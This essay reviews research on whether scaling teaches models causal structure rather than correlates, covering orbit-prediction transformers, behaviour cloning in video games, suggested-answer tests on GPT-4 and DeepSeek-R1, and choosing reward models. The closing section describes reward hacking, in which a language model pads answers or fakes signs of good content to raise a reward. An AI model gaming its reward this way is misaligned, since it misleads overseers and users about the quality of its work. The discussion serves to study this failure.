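The causal hierarchy theorem limits only what anyone can learn from observational data, so it does not settle this dispute. Published reports of randomised trials describe the results of interventions. A model that learned from such reports, and could tell which to trust, would have evidence that the hospital records lack.

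The authors accepted in reply that models would learn to imitate human discussions of causes, but doubted that models would do so robustly. They doubted even more that this stated knowledge would guide a model's internal reasoning. For example, a language model could explain correctly that red tags do not make people ill and still use the tags to predict who is ill. Doing so would lower its loss in the first hospital.

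By the formula of Marty and colleagues, more data favours the true causal structure over a correlate only if the true structure also predicts better. This counts against a further objection, that a model has to find more compact descriptions as it absorbs more data and will therefore lose the correlates. The objection assumes that correlates are shallow patterns, which drop out one by one, and that the true structure will always be among the good descriptions.

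### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Newton's law of gravitation is a good test of the compression argument, because one short formula accounts for every orbit. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each body would be next. The network had 109 million parameters. On held-out solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

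They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. When they applied symbolic regression to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law in every sample.

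Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the network probably does not compute cosines of cosines, and the odd results more likely mean that no simple law fits its predictions. The comparison model also had an advantage, because the transformer had only the planets' paths, and a planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two measured forces from each test system and, in another experiment, training it on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network still did not recover the law.

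A model can predict planetary positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Kepler predicted them from the shapes of the orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes by a force. If geometry predicts the next position as well as gravity does, representing gravity will not improve a network's held-out score.

The same study found something similar in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict the next move from game records and trained them to reproduce the position on the board. The reproduced boards contained errors but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to have kept the information needed for the next move and lost some of the rest. Networks that followed the true board more closely in the researchers' tests also did better on new tasks that depended on it, such as deciding which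 player had more pieces.

Vafa and colleagues tested only one size of orbit network, which is small by current standards, so their experiment cannot show that a larger one would fail. But the network was trained on 20 billion items of data, all generated by one simple law, and it still did not extrapolate according to that law.

### Game-playing models of four sizes

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, did vary size, and their results are more favourable to scale. They began with a miniature version of the brake-light problem. The input shows whether there is an obstacle and whether the driver braked a moment ago, along with three random numbers. The driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several moments, so the light is usually on when the driver brakes. To measure what a network had learned, they computed

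c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle)

which grows without limit as the network comes to brake only for obstacles. Every network with at least one non-linear layer approached the causal solution, and deeper ones got there faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the problem. That is surprising, because gradient descent on a linear classifier should eventually find such a rule, so the result may depend on the training settings.

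In this problem, the obstacle always predicts the correct answer, while the light predicts the wrong one whenever an obstacle appears or disappears. The causal model therefore has the lower loss, and scale only has to help training find it. With the red tag, the correlational model has the lower loss, so better training would find that model instead.

For the main experiment, Yue and colleagues recorded people playing a range of 3D video games and trained networks to predict the players' keyboard and mouse actions. The networks had between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters and learned from between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. Each network saw the recent images and the player's previous actions, so it could copy the last action as the driving networks had done. To test for copying, the researchers replaced some images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the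 actions alone, and measured how much the prediction changed:

KL( f(images, actions), f(altered images, actions) )

Here f gives the network's probabilities for the next action, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A high score means the network relies heavily on the images. The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, of about 30 million frames.

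The score measures how much a network relies on images, which also contain correlates. In the original thought experiment, the brake light was part of the image, so a network that braked because of the light could get a high score. Yue and colleagues also found that the score kept rising after a network had begun to overfit and its predictions on held-out games had stopped improving.

Larger networks did not always play better. The table gives averages over three attempts in two simple games that the researchers built for testing.

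| Parameters | Hovercraft lap, seconds | Shooting game, hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

The largest network did best or tied for best in both games, and evaluators who compared videos of commercial games also preferred it. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they did not know which network had produced each video.

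Factors other than scale also reduced copying. A separate module for working out the details of each action helped, and the training data included some corrections (under 1%), in which a person took over when a trained network got stuck. These corrections come from situations that the network's own actions had created, and Kirk and Krueger say a fixed dataset lacks this kind of data.

These results do not contradict the argument about shorts and ice cream. A commenter pointed out that ERM relies on correlates even when the training data contain counterexamples, as in Waterbirds. The authors replied that more data and computing power could probably solve most such cases. The game recordings are such a case, because the screen shows most of what the player was reacting to. But larger models alone may not be enough even in these cases, since Sagawa and colleagues found that larger reweighted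 networks did worse on the rare groups in Waterbirds.

Yue and colleagues also ran into a failure that their held-out recordings could not reveal. Early networks had good offline scores but played badly. Every training and test recording had been compressed as video, but the images in live play had not. The live program also resized images with a different function, though people could not see the difference. The team had to compare the network's predictions on compressed and uncompressed video to find the cause. Using the same resizing function everywhere and varying the training images reduced the gap.

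### Further training and irrelevant additions

Developers might correct a pretrained model that relies on a correlate by training it further in the place where they will use it. When a reader asked why a model would not fail at first and then learn, Kirk and Krueger answered that more ERM on new data may only replace the old correlates with new ones. For example, retraining a tag rule in the second hospital would just reverse the link between the tag and the prediction. They thought that training through interaction, where the model observes the results of its own actions, would be more promising, but left open whether it would be enough.

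In the same discussion, one reader cited the success of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on mathematical word problems as a sign that scaling could produce causal reasoning. The authors replied that doing well on a certain distribution of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly.

One way to test the difference is to add something irrelevant to a problem. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) added "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, without changing the model's written reasoning. In a second test, they left the problem unchanged and replaced the reasoning with random steps. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems) for GPT-4 and for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

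| Model and task | Unaltered | Wrong answer suggested | Random reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 82.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 84.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 94.6% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 98.2% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 96.2% | 96.0% | 85.8% |

The suggestion lowered GPT-4's score by 17 points on addition, a task it otherwise did almost perfectly, but did not lower its scores on the other two tasks. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than two points on any of them. A model unaffected by a suggested answer might still be misled by other irrelevant additions, such as an extra number in a word problem. Both models are also well behind those of 2026, so the table cannot show whether current models still fail. The noun-deletion tests on newer models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro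 were too indirect to show this either.

Fu and colleagues regard the last column as a good sign for DeepSeek-R1. They think a model's answer should depend on its reasoning, so random steps should lower its accuracy. But GPT-4 was arguably right to ignore nonsense and add the numbers correctly. As with the edited hospital records, somebody still has to judge what the model should rely on.

They attribute the stronger dependence on reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. In their experiments, this dependence grew during such training. Models trained to imitate a larger model's written solutions (distillation) showed no such improvement. This fits Kirk and Krueger's guess that a model learns more about causes from the results of its own attempts than from a fixed set of examples. The evidence is indirect,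 though, because the study measures how an answer depends on the text before it, not whether the model understands causes in the world.

### Choosing a reward model

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers train a reward model to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

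The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A natural way to choose between reward models is to compare their held-out preference accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Length can become a correlate here because a more complete answer usually takes more words. Suppose, with invented figures, that people always prefer the answer of higher quality. One reward model scores answers by their length, which has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. Another scores them by imperfect signs of good content, which have a correlation of 0.6. If all these quantities are jointly normally distributed, a reward with correlation ρ picks the preferred answer with probability

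½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is about 75% for length and 70% for content, so a developer who goes by held-out accuracy will choose length.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how the developer uses the reward. If the developer only uses it to pick one of 16 ordinary answers from a language model, length is the better reward. The longest of the 16 is on average 1.24 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 1.06 for the answer with the best signs of content. But if the developer trains the language model on the reward, the language model can learn to pad its answers, which raises the length score without limit and adds no quality. With the other reward model, the language model has to improve the content or learn to fake the signs of it. Held-out pairs contain answers that nobody wrote to raise the reward, so testing on them resembles picking from ordinary answers, not training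 on the reward.

Imbalance hides the problem here too. People preferred the shorter answer in about 25% of the pairs, and the length model gets all of those wrong but still scores about 75% overall. Scoring these pairs separately would reveal the failure, and giving them the same total weight as the other pairs would reduce the model's accuracy to 50%. But if a confident tone also went with quality, balancing the pairs by length might not remove the reward for tone.

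*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* trained reward models for simulated robots on a limited number of preferences. Robots that optimised those rewards behaved badly, and the researchers concluded that the reward models were causally confused. Kirk and Krueger think it more likely that the reward models simply had too little data for a hard task and no pretraining. They warn against extending the result to other settings.

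Fu and colleagues offer some evidence from language models. In their comparison, RLHF made answers depend less on reasoning, while training with checked answers made them depend more on it. One possible reason is that a reward model can give a high score to an answer that merely looks well reasoned, whereas checking a sum rewards only the correct result. The comparison does not test this explanation on its own, because the two kinds of training also use different tasks.

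A more direct test would be to train a small language model on each candidate reward and have people judge the answers it then writes. This takes far more work than scoring held-out pairs, but it measures how good the answers are after a model has learned to raise the reward.
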